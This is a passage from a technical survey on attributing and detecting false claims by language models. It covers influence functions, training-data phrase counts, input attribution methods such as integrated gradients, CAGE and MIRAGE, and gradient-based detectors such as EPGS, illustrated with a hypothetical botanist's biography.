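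Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) illustrate this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* with a model that says Mount Everest is in Arizona, then correctly gives "Mount Everest" as its answer. They collected false statements of this kind from six open models during training and turned each one into a multiple-choice question. After training rewarded a false statement, the models became, on average, 4.8 percentage points more likely to choose it. For false statements about questions the models had not trained on, the increase was only 0.2 points.

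In Atmakuru and Goyal's test on trivia questions, the models memorised false statements almost equally strongly whether or not they went on to correct them. The models also became less likely to reject the false statements. When "None of the above" was an option, they chose it 7.2 points less often after the rewarded attempt.

The effect was generally stronger for harder questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that this is because the training method weights each attempt by how far its reward exceeds the average for that question. In the usual form of this calculation, a correct attempt gets a weight of about 2.6 if it is the only one of eight that is right, but about 0.6 if six are right. Training may therefore most strongly reinforce guesses about the subjects the model knows least about.

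An increase of a few points is modest, and choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. But the probability of generating the false statements also rose, and 27% to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false facts, depending on the model and dataset.

If "Gothenburg" began as one of the model's own guesses during training, it didn't come from a web page. An influence function could find that guess only if the developer had saved the model's guesses and included them in the search.

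### When there is no document to find

An influence function scores only examples that exist. If nobody ever published an obituary of Lindqvarn, there is no obituary to score, but the method will still rank all the documents for "Gothenburg" and put one of them first. A gap in the model's knowledge could therefore show up only indirectly, perhaps as weak scores, scores spread thinly over many documents, or a list in which nothing supports the claim.

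Weak scores are a bad guide to missing knowledge because a word's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in it. The gradient includes a factor of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the word. Other things being equal, the raw scores for a guess with a probability of 0.10 would therefore be 18 times as large as those for a well-learned word with a probability of 0.95, so missing knowledge could produce stronger scores than solid knowledge. Normalising the scores avoids this effect but discards most of the information their size could have provided.

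The results from Ruis and colleagues also give no reason to treat concentrated influence as a sign that the model has a source, or scattered influence as a sign that it lacks one. They found that a few documents had far more influence than the rest for both factual and reasoning questions. In their 35-billion-parameter model, influence was slightly more concentrated for reasoning questions, whose answers never appeared in the top 500 documents, than for factual ones, though they caution that this difference may be noise. On the reasoning question with the most concentrated scores, the top document was unrelated to the prompt.

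The remaining possibility is to read the top documents and see whether any of them supports the claim. The argument from absence then runs as follows:

1. If the model knows a fact, the searched data contains a document that supports it.
2. The method ranks at least one such document near the top.
3. If the claim rests on missing knowledge, no supporting document appears near the top.
4. So if no supporting document appears, the claim rests on missing knowledge.

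The first premise has exceptions. Sindlinger and colleagues cite research in which models recalled facts even though the training data contained no matching text that mentioned both entities. The explanations were that some answers are likely in general and that related facts can help. The third premise can also fail, because a model may not learn a fact from a document that states it. But the second premise is the weakest, and its effect is easy to calculate.

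Let $g$ be the share of claims that rest on missing knowledge, and let $r$ be the share of known facts for which a supporting document reaches the top 500. Assume, generously, that this never happens for missing knowledge. Then

$$P(\text{missing} \mid \text{none found}) = \frac{g}{g + (1-g)(1-r)}$$

Suppose that 30 of 100 claims result from missing knowledge and that $r$ is 55%, the rate at which Ruis and colleagues found answers for their smaller model. The search finds nothing for the 30 missing facts, but it also finds nothing for 45% of the 70 known facts, or 31.5 of them. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for 30 of the 61.5 empty searches, so an empty search raises the probability that knowledge is missing from 30% to 49%. With the larger model's rate of 30%, the probability rises only to 38%.

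The table shows the result for other assumptions.

| Known facts with a supporting document in the top 500 | 5% of claims rest on missing knowledge | 30% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7% | 38% | 77% |
| 55% | 10% | 49% | 84% |
| 90% | 34% | 81% | 96% |

The first column of results roughly fits strong models writing about subjects with Wikipedia pages, since Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had stored all but 2% to 5% of such facts. An empty search there would give little reason to suspect a gap. The last column might suit obscure people such as Lindqvarn, but most claims about them would already be doubtful before the search. If 30% of claims rest on missing knowledge, the method would have to find support for about 95% of known facts before an empty search made a gap 90% likely.

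The 55% is only a stand-in for the rate in the formula, which covers only correctly answered questions. It is the share of all questions, 22 of 40, that had a supporting document in the top 500. The model answered 20 of the 40 correctly, and anywhere from 2 to all 20 of those could be among the 22.

The calculation also leaves out recall failures, which weaken the argument further. Suppose the model learned that Lindqvarn taught at Lund but wrote "Uppsala". Documents about Lund don't support the claim about Uppsala, so a search for support would probably find nothing, as it would for missing knowledge. Suppose also that 15 of the 100 claims are recall failures, 30 rest on missing knowledge and the other 55 are facts that the model recalled correctly. If searches find support for 55% of the correctly recalled facts, about 70 of the 100 searches would find nothing. Missing knowledge would account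 for 43% of these, and missing knowledge and recall failures together for 65%. An empty search is therefore a better reason to check a claim than to conclude that the model never learned the fact.

### Counting phrases in the training data

A more direct way to find out whether a subject is missing from the training data is to count how often it appears there. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) counted how often short token sequences from each question and answer occurred in RedPajama, a public collection of 1.3 trillion tokens. They then tested whether the counts could separate correct answers from false ones for two models trained on that collection.

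The counts were weak evidence by themselves. For the larger model, question-based counts had an AUROC of about 0.6 on two sets of general-knowledge questions. They had no value on a third set, where a passage supplied with the question contained the answer. The probability the model assigned to its answer was consistently a better signal.

Adding counts to that probability helped a little. On equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, a simple classifier's accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1% on TriviaQA and from 71.2% to 72.8% on CoQA, the set with supplied passages. The larger rise on NQ-Open, from 58.8% to 72.7%, overstates the benefit, because a single cutoff on the answer's probability reached 64.2% and the results varied widely from run to run. In some of the errors the counts helped catch, the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer, which is unrelated to missing knowledge.

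The results were weak partly because a collection can contain a fact without containing its exact wording. A newspaper could report Lindqvarn's death in Kiruna without using the words "Lindqvarn died in Kiruna". In the NQ-Open questions, 44% of five-token sequences and 21% of four-token sequences appeared nowhere in the collection. Many of the missing sequences were ordinary, such as "asked king to send him".

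Counting documents that mention both Lindqvarn and Kiruna would avoid the problem of wording, but it brings back the circularity, since the user would need to know the right city. Counting mentions of Lindqvarn alone avoids the circularity. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which models answered less accurately about entities that were rare in their training data, so a low count would be a reason to doubt the whole biography. But it couldn't show whether the claim about her death or the claim about her home town was more likely to be wrong.

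### Where stated confidence comes from

A user can also ask the model how sure it is. If the stated confidence reflected what the model had learned about the subject, it could indicate a gap. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, used gradients to investigate this in models with public training data.

The models answered a question and then gave the probability that their answer was correct. For each case, Xia and colleagues used BM25 to find ten training documents that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the part about confidence. They scored each document by the similarity between its gradient and the gradient for the whole exchange, then compared the two groups pair by pair.

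The relevant documents had the higher score in 44% of the pairs for OLMo2-13B, versus 59% for OLMo2-7B and 54% for the older OLMo-7B. Xia and colleagues suggest that OLMo2-13B may have learned to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. When Xia and colleagues left the stated probability out of the calculation, the share for OLMo2-13B fell only from 44% to 43%, and the other two models' shares barely changed. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it also means that the result depends very little on the confidence the model expressed. The scores probably reflect the wording of the question, the answer and the request for a probability.

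Xia and colleagues found that, for OLMo2-13B, relevant documents tended to win more of the comparisons on questions the model answered correctly than on those it answered incorrectly. This resembles the evidence that the argument from absence would need. However, the pattern did not appear in the smaller OLMo models, and Xia and colleagues use the measure only to compare large groups of answers, because the scores for individual documents are too noisy to assess a single answer.

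## Attribution to the prompt and to earlier sentences

The model learned that Edda Lindqvarn taught at Lund and says so when asked directly, so searching the training data can't explain why it wrote Uppsala in the longer answer. Something in the context probably caused the error, most likely the earlier sentence about her doctorate, which named Uppsala. We can check this with input attribution, which scores how much each word in the prompt and the earlier part of the answer affected a later word.

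### Scoring a single word

Let $F$ be the number to explain, such as the log probability of "Uppsala", and let $x_i$ be the embedding of word $i$ in the context. The simplest method, gradient times input, gives the word the score

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} F(x)$$

This score is a straight-line estimate of how far $F$ would fall if the embedding became all zeros. If the embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1), the score is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Some researchers instead use the length of the vector of products, (0.6, −0.1), as Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) do in *Jacobian Scopes*. A length can't be negative, so this version doesn't show whether a word made "Uppsala" more or less likely.

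A gradient at a single point also misses any effect that has levelled off. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients in 2017 to fix this. The method starts from a baseline $x'$, often all zeros, moves in a straight line to the real input and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\cdot\int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(x' + \alpha\,(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

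By the chain rule, adding up the integrands for all words gives the rate at which $F$ changes along the line. The scores therefore add up to the whole change:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. It fixes the total but does little to determine how that total is divided among the words, so an equal division would also satisfy it.

Two toy functions show how the methods differ. Each has two inputs, both equal to 1, and a baseline of 0.

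| | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Deleting one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs needed: $F = x_1x_2$ | 1 each | 0.5 each | 1 each |
| Either input enough: $F = x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | 0 each | 0.5 each | 0 each |

The bottom row matters for long answers because they repeat information. If two earlier sentences mention Uppsala, deleting only one of them might change nothing, even though together they caused the error.

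Layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015, works backwards through the network. It starts with the output's score and divides it among the units in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$, and $R_j$ is the relevance assigned to unit $j$. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they get 1.5 and 0.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, down to the words. In simple networks with no bias terms, this rule gives the same result as gradient times input. Language models also multiply activations by one another in their attention layers. The rule doesn't specify how to divide relevance there, so practical versions add further rules.

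### From words to claims

A claim usually spans several tokens, so the standard approach is to score the context separately for each token and add up the scores. The result depends on which tokens the sum includes, as it does in attribution to training documents.

A bigger problem, according to Walker and Ewetz (2025) in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, is that researchers tracing an answer back to the prompt usually keep only the direct effect of each prompt sentence on the chosen output and discard the effects that pass through the model's own earlier sentences. Suppose a model is given a prompt with two sentences, A and B. It writes an intermediate sentence that depends 90% on A and 10% on B, then a conclusion that depends 80% on the intermediate sentence and 10% each on A and B. The direct scores make A and B look equally important. Adding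 the effect through the intermediate sentence gives A a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82 and B only 0.18.

Their method, CAGE, does this calculation for the whole text. It takes scores from any existing method, replaces negative ones with zero, and rescales them so that the influences on each generated sentence sum to 1. If the matrix $A$ holds these direct influences, then

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

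adds up the influence along paths of every length. The sum ends after finitely many terms because influence only runs forward in the text.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on multi-step questions, arithmetic problems and a task that involves listing facts from the prompt. They used four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each test they deleted prompt sentences one after another, starting with the highest-scoring, and tracked how quickly the probability of the original output fell. CAGE won all 40 comparisons in each of three sets, 120 in total, with average improvements of 11% to 16%. The opponent was always the same underlying method with its direct scores simply added up. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on the multi-step questions, where a lower number means a faster fall:

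| Underlying method | Direct scores summed | CAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.474 | 0.412 |
| Attention times integrated gradients | 0.470 | 0.418 |
| Replacing sentences with text from another model | 0.358 | 0.319 |
| Deleting sentences, change in log probability | 0.341 | 0.307 |
| Deleting sentences, change in all next-word probabilities | 0.332 | 0.320 |

The underlying attribution method mattered more than the graph. Within CAGE, the log-probability version of deletion beat integrated gradients in 22 of 24 comparisons (twelve combinations of model and task, with two measures each). These comparisons are biased towards deletion, though, because the test itself deletes sentences in the same way.

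CAGE also did better in 17 of 20 comparisons on arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences mixed in, where the researchers knew which sentences mattered. None of the tests involved tracing false claims. CAGE replaces negative scores with zero, which is a drawback for tracing a false claim because a sentence that made the claim less likely disappears from the graph. Walker and Ewetz tried keeping the negative scores, but the values grew and flipped sign along the paths, and the results got worse.

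### Older doubts about saliency maps

Researchers first used these methods on images, where the scores form a "saliency map" of important pixels. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues published a sanity check for these maps. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned, and computed the maps again. For some popular methods, the new maps looked much like the old ones. Plain gradients passed the test, but methods that multiply the gradient by the input could still produce a convincing outline of the object, because the input already contained that outline.

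Blair Bilodeau and colleagues later proved a more general limit. For sufficiently flexible models, methods that satisfy completeness and a linearity condition, including integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how the output responds to a small change in an input. The reason is easiest to see with a single input. If $F$ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input, the integrated gradient is 1 whether $F$ is rising, flat or falling at the real input.

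The scores may still be useful for language models, but these results mean that each use needs its own test, even when the method has been proven to satisfy completeness.

### Attention sinks and unnatural inputs

Many language models direct a lot of attention to the first few tokens of a text regardless of their content, a pattern called an attention sink. Liu and colleagues show how this can distort integrated gradients. When they examined why Llama-3.2 1B predicted that a person was "liberal", the plain gradient pointed to the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients gave much of the credit to the start of the text.

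The path from the baseline caused this. When the embeddings were about 1% of their normal size, the input was unlike anything the model had seen in training. The gradients there were large and concentrated on the earliest tokens, so they dominated the average. Further along the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest scores. This is one example, but any path from an all-zero baseline passes through such inputs.

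The evidence from a larger benchmark is more mixed. Liu and colleagues tested six models on two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and predicting the last word of a translation. They removed the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and measured how much the log probability of the correct word fell. Integrated gradients did clearly worse than gradient times input in six of the twelve combinations of model and task, about equally well in five, and clearly better only in translation with Gemma-3 4B.

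Some of these differences depended on how the researchers removed a token. For Gemma-3 1B on the story passages, gradient times input scored 1.56 and integrated gradients 0.69 when they set the token's embedding to zero. When they replaced the token with a padding token instead, the scores were 0.80 and 0.81, and integrated gradients also lost its advantage on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

Two new methods that never use the word being explained performed best in most cases. One of them scores tokens by their effect on the direction in which the model's predictions change most easily. This result is useful for open-ended text, but it also shows that a method can pass a deletion test without using the word it is explaining. Passing may therefore be weak evidence that a method can explain an error that lies entirely in the choice between "Uppsala" and "Lund".

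### Whether the scores beat random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, compared attribution scores with random choices. They kept the 20% of words with the highest scores, removed the rest and measured how much of the model's original confidence survived:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept words}) - s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input}) - s(\text{empty input})}$$

In one of their examples, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positive-sentiment score of 0.78, compared with 0.50 for no text. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the score is 0.72, so retention is 0.22/0.28, or 0.79. If unrelated words fill the gaps, retention drops to 0.39. They repeated each test with 50 random sets of words and recorded how often the explanation scored better than the random sets.

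One test compared deleting the words an attribution method ranked highest with deleting random words. It covered seven models, four classification tasks and two methods, attention and gradients. In 18 of the 56 combinations, deleting random words affected the model's prediction more in over half of the comparisons. Most of these failures came from gradients, which sometimes ranked words like "a" highest. The result could also reverse when words were replaced instead of deleted. For Llama-3.2 on a reasoning task, the words ranked highest by attention had more effect than random words 86% of the time with deletion, but only 43% with replacement.

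The methods performed more similarly on long text. In tests of GPT-2 with several prompts, the gap between attention and gradients reached 11.8 percentage points on single sentences but only 2.1 on full film reviews. Both methods worked well on long reviews for the more capable models, so the smaller gap isn't simply due to both failing. Many different selections of words will preserve a long review's verdict because the review repeats it many times, whereas a biography states most of its facts once.

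Basu and Chakraborty also found no correlation between how well an explanation passed their test and how closely it matched the words people marked as important. A small correlation is still possible, but looking sensible does not show that an explanation would pass a test.

A test can also favor a method just because it keeps more of the text. One older metric keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so methods that give higher scores overall keep more words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that random scores beat four standard gradient methods on this metric for film reviews, 0.132 to at most 0.089. The random scores kept about 80 words on average, and the gradient methods about 20.

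Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of words on average. For example, squaring scores of 0.9 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.41. After the correction, the gradient methods beat random scores on average at finding words that preserve the output, but no method was consistently best.

Huang and Chan's study is the closest of these to the Lindqvarn case because its tests included biographies from the WikiBio dataset. All four gradient methods beat random scores at finding words that preserve the output, for both models tested. When the test removed the high-scoring words and measured how much the output changed, all four did worse than random scores for one of the two models. These results only weakly support using any of the methods to explain a particular sentence in a biography.

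A deletion test can show that removing certain words, in a certain way, changes the output more than removing others does. This is causal evidence about the model, but it doesn't show that the words favoured the false claim over the true one unless the test measures the effect on both. If the rest of the answer stays fixed, the test measures only the direct effect on the claim. It leaves out any effect through the intervening sentences, which the model would have written differently without the deleted words.

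### Deleting text directly

If deletion is the test, a researcher could skip the gradients and delete. For a response $R$ to a question $Q$ with a context $C$, the score for a passage $s_i$ is

$$\tau_i = \log p(R \mid Q, C) - \log p(R \mid Q, C \setminus s_i)$$

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) point out that deleting each passage in turn to measure its effect takes one run of the model per passage, plus one for the full context, which is slow when the context has hundreds of sentences. They made it more than 300 times as fast by reusing earlier computations, deleting whole paragraphs before single sentences, and using a small model in place of the large one. Scores from a one-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model in the same family. Even the fast versions were better than gradient size or attention weights at finding the passages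 whose deletion mattered most.

They worked with questions whose answers were in the supplied text. Using a small model as a stand-in is riskier when the large model answers from memory, since the small one may not have learned the same facts. A short biography doesn't need a stand-in, though. The Lindqvarn answer has six sentences, so one run on the full text and one with each of the first five sentences removed would score every earlier sentence against every later one. That is only six runs, so gradients would save very little computation.

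Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine the two approaches. Their method, MIRAGE, is for systems that search for documents and give them to the model along with the question. It first removes all the documents at once and measures how far the model's prediction shifts at each word of the answer. Words with an unusually large shift count as dependent on the documents. For each of these, MIRAGE finds the word the model would have preferred without the documents, $y^*$, and scores every document token $j$ by

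$$a_j = \big\lVert \nabla_{x_j}\big(p(y) - p(y^*)\big) \big\rVert$$

It then cites the documents that contain the highest-scoring tokens. It therefore uses deletion to determine whether a word needs a source, and a contrastive gradient to choose which source to name.

On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human judgements of which documents supported an answer 83% of the time without tuning, about the same as a large model trained to judge whether one text supports another. On longer answers, its citations had an F1 of 46%, against 31% for those the model Zephyr wrote when asked to cite its sources. For LLaMA 2 the difference was small, 28% against 26%. An automatic judge produced these F1 scores, and Qi and colleagues show that similar wording can cause it to make mistakes.

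Nobody seems to have compared MIRAGE directly with deleting one document at a time. The two methods should differ most when two documents state the same fact. Deleting either one would change little, so both could get low deletion scores. MIRAGE removes both together and would detect the dependence, and Qi and colleagues report that it may then cite both. Deletion has the advantage that its score measures the effect of removing a document, while MIRAGE still uses a gradient to choose which document to cite.

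### When the prompt has little influence

In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a model answering a question about library alarms states that entering a code prevents false alarms. The document it was given says only that a code stops an alarm that has already gone off. The automatic judge and the model both cited this document. MIRAGE cited nothing, because the model's statement didn't depend enough on any document. The model may have made up a claim that has no source in the supplied text.

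This is a promising use of input attribution, but it's a single example, and Qi and colleagues don't report how often the method catches unsupported claims. In the version without tuning, a word counts as dependent if its shift is more than one standard deviation above the average for that answer. Even an answer that almost completely ignored its documents would usually have some words above that line. CAGE also can't show that the prompt had little influence, because the influences it traces back to the prompt always sum to 1.

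The documents' influence on a claim doesn't show whether the claim is true. The model can ignore the documents and correctly recall a fact from training, so a claim with low influence may be true. It can also misread a document, so a claim with high influence may be false.

The original Lindqvarn biography is harder still because the user asked for it without supplying any documents. The prompt doesn't state that she came from Umeå or that she died in Gothenburg, so low attribution to the prompt can't distinguish the true claim from the false one.

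Attribution to her name might show whether the model used something it had learned about Lindqvarn or mostly guessed. Suppose a tester replaces "Edda Lindqvarn" with the name of another Swedish botanist, and the probability of "Umeå" falls from 0.60 to 0.01 while that of "Gothenburg" only falls from 0.40 to 0.35. The model was then using something it had learned about Lindqvarn to produce "Umeå", but "Gothenburg" was mostly a guess at a city for a Swedish botanist. Cheang and colleagues found support for this idea in short completions when they blocked attention to the subject's name. Errors that depended little on the name were fairly easy to detect from the model's internal signals.

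But the same experiment shows where the idea fails. If the model had learned to connect Lindqvarn with Gothenburg because she lectured there, the false claim would also depend strongly on her name. Some true claims would depend less on the name, because the model could work out that she was Swedish from the look of her surname, or from the word "Umeå" once it had written it. Weak dependence on the name is a reason to suspect that the model guessed, but the guess may still be correct.

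### Errors that lead to more errors

An early false claim becomes part of the context, so it can cause later ones. Muru Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in 2023 with yes-or-no questions, such as whether a number is prime. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave the wrong answer immediately and then a false justification, such as factors the number doesn't have. When the researchers presented the false justifications separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of them as wrong and GPT-4 identified 87%. So most of these later errors came from generating text to fit the first answer, not from missing knowledge.

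The finding by Zhang and colleagues seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, in which falsifying the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies left the accuracy of the rest almost unchanged. The results probably differ because a justification has to agree with the answer it justifies, whereas a biography can give the wrong date of birth and still name the right university. Both experiments used models that are now old, and reasoning before answering should reduce the problem that Zhang and colleagues found. Still, the results suggest that one error is likely to cause another only when the later claim has to be consistent with the earlier one.

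Suppose a different biography of Lindqvarn opens by calling her Norwegian, then says that she came from Bergen and worked at a museum there. All three claims are false. A fact-checker would count three errors, but there may be only one to explain. Input attribution could separate the first error from its consequences in roughly this way:

1. Label the claims as true or false by fact-checking.
2. For each false claim, score the influence of every earlier sentence.
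3. Treat a false claim with little influence from earlier false claims as a possible first error.
4. Correct that claim in the text and see whether the later ones change.

The last step is essential because the scores measure influence, not error. If changing "Norwegian" to "Swedish" lowers the probability of "Bergen" from 0.45 to 0.02, the home town was a consequence of the nationality. The same test can miss the nationality's effect on the museum, because the model might still name a museum in Bergen while "Bergen" remains in the text. A graph like CAGE's is designed to follow such indirect effects through the intermediate sentence. If the museum depends 10% directly on the nationality and 70% on the home town, which itself depends 80% on the nationality, the museum's total dependence on the nationality is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66. Another option is to correct the nationality, let the model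 rewrite everything after it many times, and count how often the later errors return. This takes more computation but relies on fewer assumptions.

No study discussed here has tried this procedure on false claims in long answers. The procedure would also miss errors caused by a true sentence, as is suspected in the original biography. To catch these errors, the tester should also edit true sentences and compare the probabilities of the false word and the correct one. Suppose the model gives "Uppsala" a probability of 0.50 and "Lund" 0.20 as the place where she taught. After the tester removes the university from the sentence about her doctorate, "Uppsala" falls to 0.15 and "Lund" rises to 0.60. The log of the ratio of "Uppsala" to "Lund" falls from 0.9 to −1.4, which is strong evidence that the earlier mention of Uppsala caused the error. Unless the edit gave away the answer, the rise of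 "Lund" also confirms that the false claim was a recall failure.

The test is less informative when the correct answer never appears. Editing the earlier sentences might change "Gothenburg" to "Stockholm" or "Malmö" without making "Kiruna" likely. This could mean that the model never learned where Lindqvarn died, or that none of the edits prompted it to recall what it had learned.

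## Gradient signals inside the model as a warning of false claims

If the model never learned that Edda Lindqvarn died in Kiruna, there may be no training document or earlier sentence that explains well why it wrote "Gothenburg". Gradients could still help a detector flag the claim, because a claim the model has learned poorly might produce a recognisable pattern, such as an unusually large gradient or one that changes easily.

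### What the size of a gradient measures

The simplest such signal is the length of the loss gradient on the model's own answer. A long gradient means a small change to the parameters could change the answer's probability a lot, which might suggest weak knowledge.

That length depends largely on the model's confidence, though, because the gradient contains the factor $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the word. It also depends on how sensitive the candidate words' scores are to the parameters. A confident error will therefore stand out only if the scores are sensitive enough to make up for the small $1-p$.

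### Adding noise to the question

Liew and colleagues combine the gradient's length with a test of how easily its direction changes. Their method, EPGS (embedding-perturbed gradient sensitivity), works as follows:

1. The model answers a question, and a separate tool finds the main named entity in the answer. The loss counts only the tokens of that entity.
2. The method adds random noise to the embeddings of the question.
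3. It computes the gradient of the loss twice, with and without the noise, for the parameters of the model's last layer.
4. It multiplies the length of the noise-free gradient by the change in direction:

$$S = \lVert g_{\text{clean}} \rVert \cdot \big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\big)$$

Suppose the gradient without noise is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If noise turns it into (4, 3), the cosine is 0.96 and the score is 5 × (1 − 0.96) = 0.2. If noise turns it into (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the score is 5 × (1 − 0) = 5. A high score is a warning that the answer may be false.

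Liew and colleagues used short questions to compare EPGS with six other detectors, none of which needs training on labelled errors. Four use the model's probabilities or repeated answers, and two, Eigenscore and Effective Rank, use patterns in the hidden states. EPGS had the highest AUROC in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets.

That result depends on how the researchers decided which answers were correct. For the main comparison they used BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning between an answer and a reference. They then repeated it with a measure of shared words. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

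| Dataset | EPGS, labels from meaning | Best rival | EPGS, labels from shared words | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| SQuAD (questions on Wikipedia passages) | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Natural Questions (Google searches) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With the second set of labels, EPGS came first in only six of the 12 combinations. Liew and colleagues reply that counting shared words penalises correct answers that are worded differently. That is true, but similarity in meaning can also mislead, since two cities can be similar in meaning when only one is the right answer. Neither measure can replace human checking. In one example published by Liew and colleagues, the question asks which certificate people often earn after high school, the reference answer is "elementary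 school education certificate", and the model's answer, "GED", counts as an error.

The more interesting test used confident errors, which are hard for most detectors to catch. The researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions where the answers agreed, so the remaining errors were ones the model made consistently. EPGS again did best in every comparison, with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.78 on three datasets with two models. Its lead ranged from about 0.12 on SQuAD to 0.005 for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, where it scored 0.766 and the best rival 0.761. The selection also handicaps detectors that rely on disagreement between answers, because it removes the questions where the answers disagreed.

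### Flat facts and sharp errors

Liew and colleagues explain these results by hypothesising that confident errors rest on brittle memorisation. In their account, the loss for a real fact stays low over a wide region of parameter values, while the loss for a confident error is low only in a narrow region with steep sides.

Suppose a model has one parameter, and its loss is half the curvature times the squared distance from the minimum. Moving the parameter 0.2 away from the minimum produces a gradient of 0.02 if the curvature is 0.1, and a gradient of 2 if the curvature is 10. According to the argument, noise in the question has an effect similar to moving the parameters, so it should disturb the gradient more for errors than for facts.

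To test this directly, the researchers estimated the largest curvature of the loss for 50 correct answers and 50 confident errors from Llama-3-8B. The curvature was on average 2.5 times as large for the errors, and it correlated with the EPGS score at 0.855. This supports a link between EPGS and curvature, but it is weaker evidence for the claim about memorisation, because confidence could produce the same pattern.

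In the simplest case of two candidate words, the curvature of the loss with respect to their scores is $p(1-p)$. That is 0.020 for a probability of 0.98 and 0.048 for 0.95, a ratio of 2.4. The gradient's length grows by a similar factor. All 100 answers had probabilities above 80%, but they could still differ this much. If the errors were slightly less confident than the correct answers, they would tend to have both sharper curvature and higher EPGS scores, regardless of what the model had memorised. Comparing EPGS with the probability of the entity alone would settle this, but none of the six rival detectors measures that probability.

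The mathematical argument also matches the method only loosely. It assumes that the gradient without noise is zero, but the length of that gradient is a factor in the EPGS score, so every answer would score zero under this assumption. The derivation gives only an upper limit on the size of the noisy gradient, so sharp curvature allows a large gradient but does not guarantee one. It also applies only to small disturbances, whereas the default noise is about 14 times as large as the embeddings of Llama-3-8B.

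The amount of noise hardly affects the results. On TriviaQA, the AUROC for Llama-3-8B was 0.813 with both the default noise and noise a hundred times smaller. Liew and colleagues conclude that the difference between facts and errors is a large-scale feature of the loss. Another explanation is that the noise contributes little and the length of the undisturbed gradient accounts for most of the score's ability to separate facts from errors. Replacing the noise with a blank prompt gave an AUROC of 0.815, and replacing it with the irrelevant sentence "I just drank a coffee" gave 0.809. Paraphrasing the question gave only 0.762, so the type of disturbance has some effect. Liew and colleagues varied the layer, the noise and the entity finder, but they didn't report how well either factor in the score performs alone.

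An older objection to interpreting sharpness comes from Laurent Dinh and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that a network can be rescaled to make its minimum sharper without changing any of its outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two parameters, $a$ and $b$. Changing them from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1 leaves the product the same, but the curvature with respect to $b$ becomes 100 times as large. Liew and colleagues respond that they compare different statements within one fixed model, so no rescaling occurs between measurements. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't establish why the curvature differs between statements.

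### Rare facts and repeated falsehoods

The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake, one of which involves rare facts. Models often learn rare facts by rote from a few texts, so these facts may also have sharp minima. Liew and colleagues acknowledge that EPGS may flag them as errors. They consider this acceptable in high-stakes settings, because the knowledge is fragile even when it is correct.

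This could be a serious problem for a biography of an obscure person. If the model learned from a single page that Lindqvarn came from Umeå, "Umeå" might get as high a score as "Gothenburg". The warning would then no longer separate what the model knows from what it doesn't, and a reader would have to check nearly every claim. None of the tests breaks down its results by the popularity of the subject, so we don't know how large the problem is.

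The opposite mistake would occur with a falsehood that many different texts repeat. The model would learn it as it learns a fact, and its minimum should be just as flat. The closest test is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. EPGS had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.70 on it with three models, clearly better than guessing but below most of its other results. The two detectors based on hidden states did worse than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.39.

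EPGS also needs a key entity. Free-form text, where an error may span a whole idea, remains an open problem according to the EPGS paper. Even in short answers, taking the gradient over every word instead of the entity lowered the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on Natural Questions from 0.70 to 0.61, apparently because ordinary words diluted the signal. On TriviaQA, where answers contain few other words, the AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

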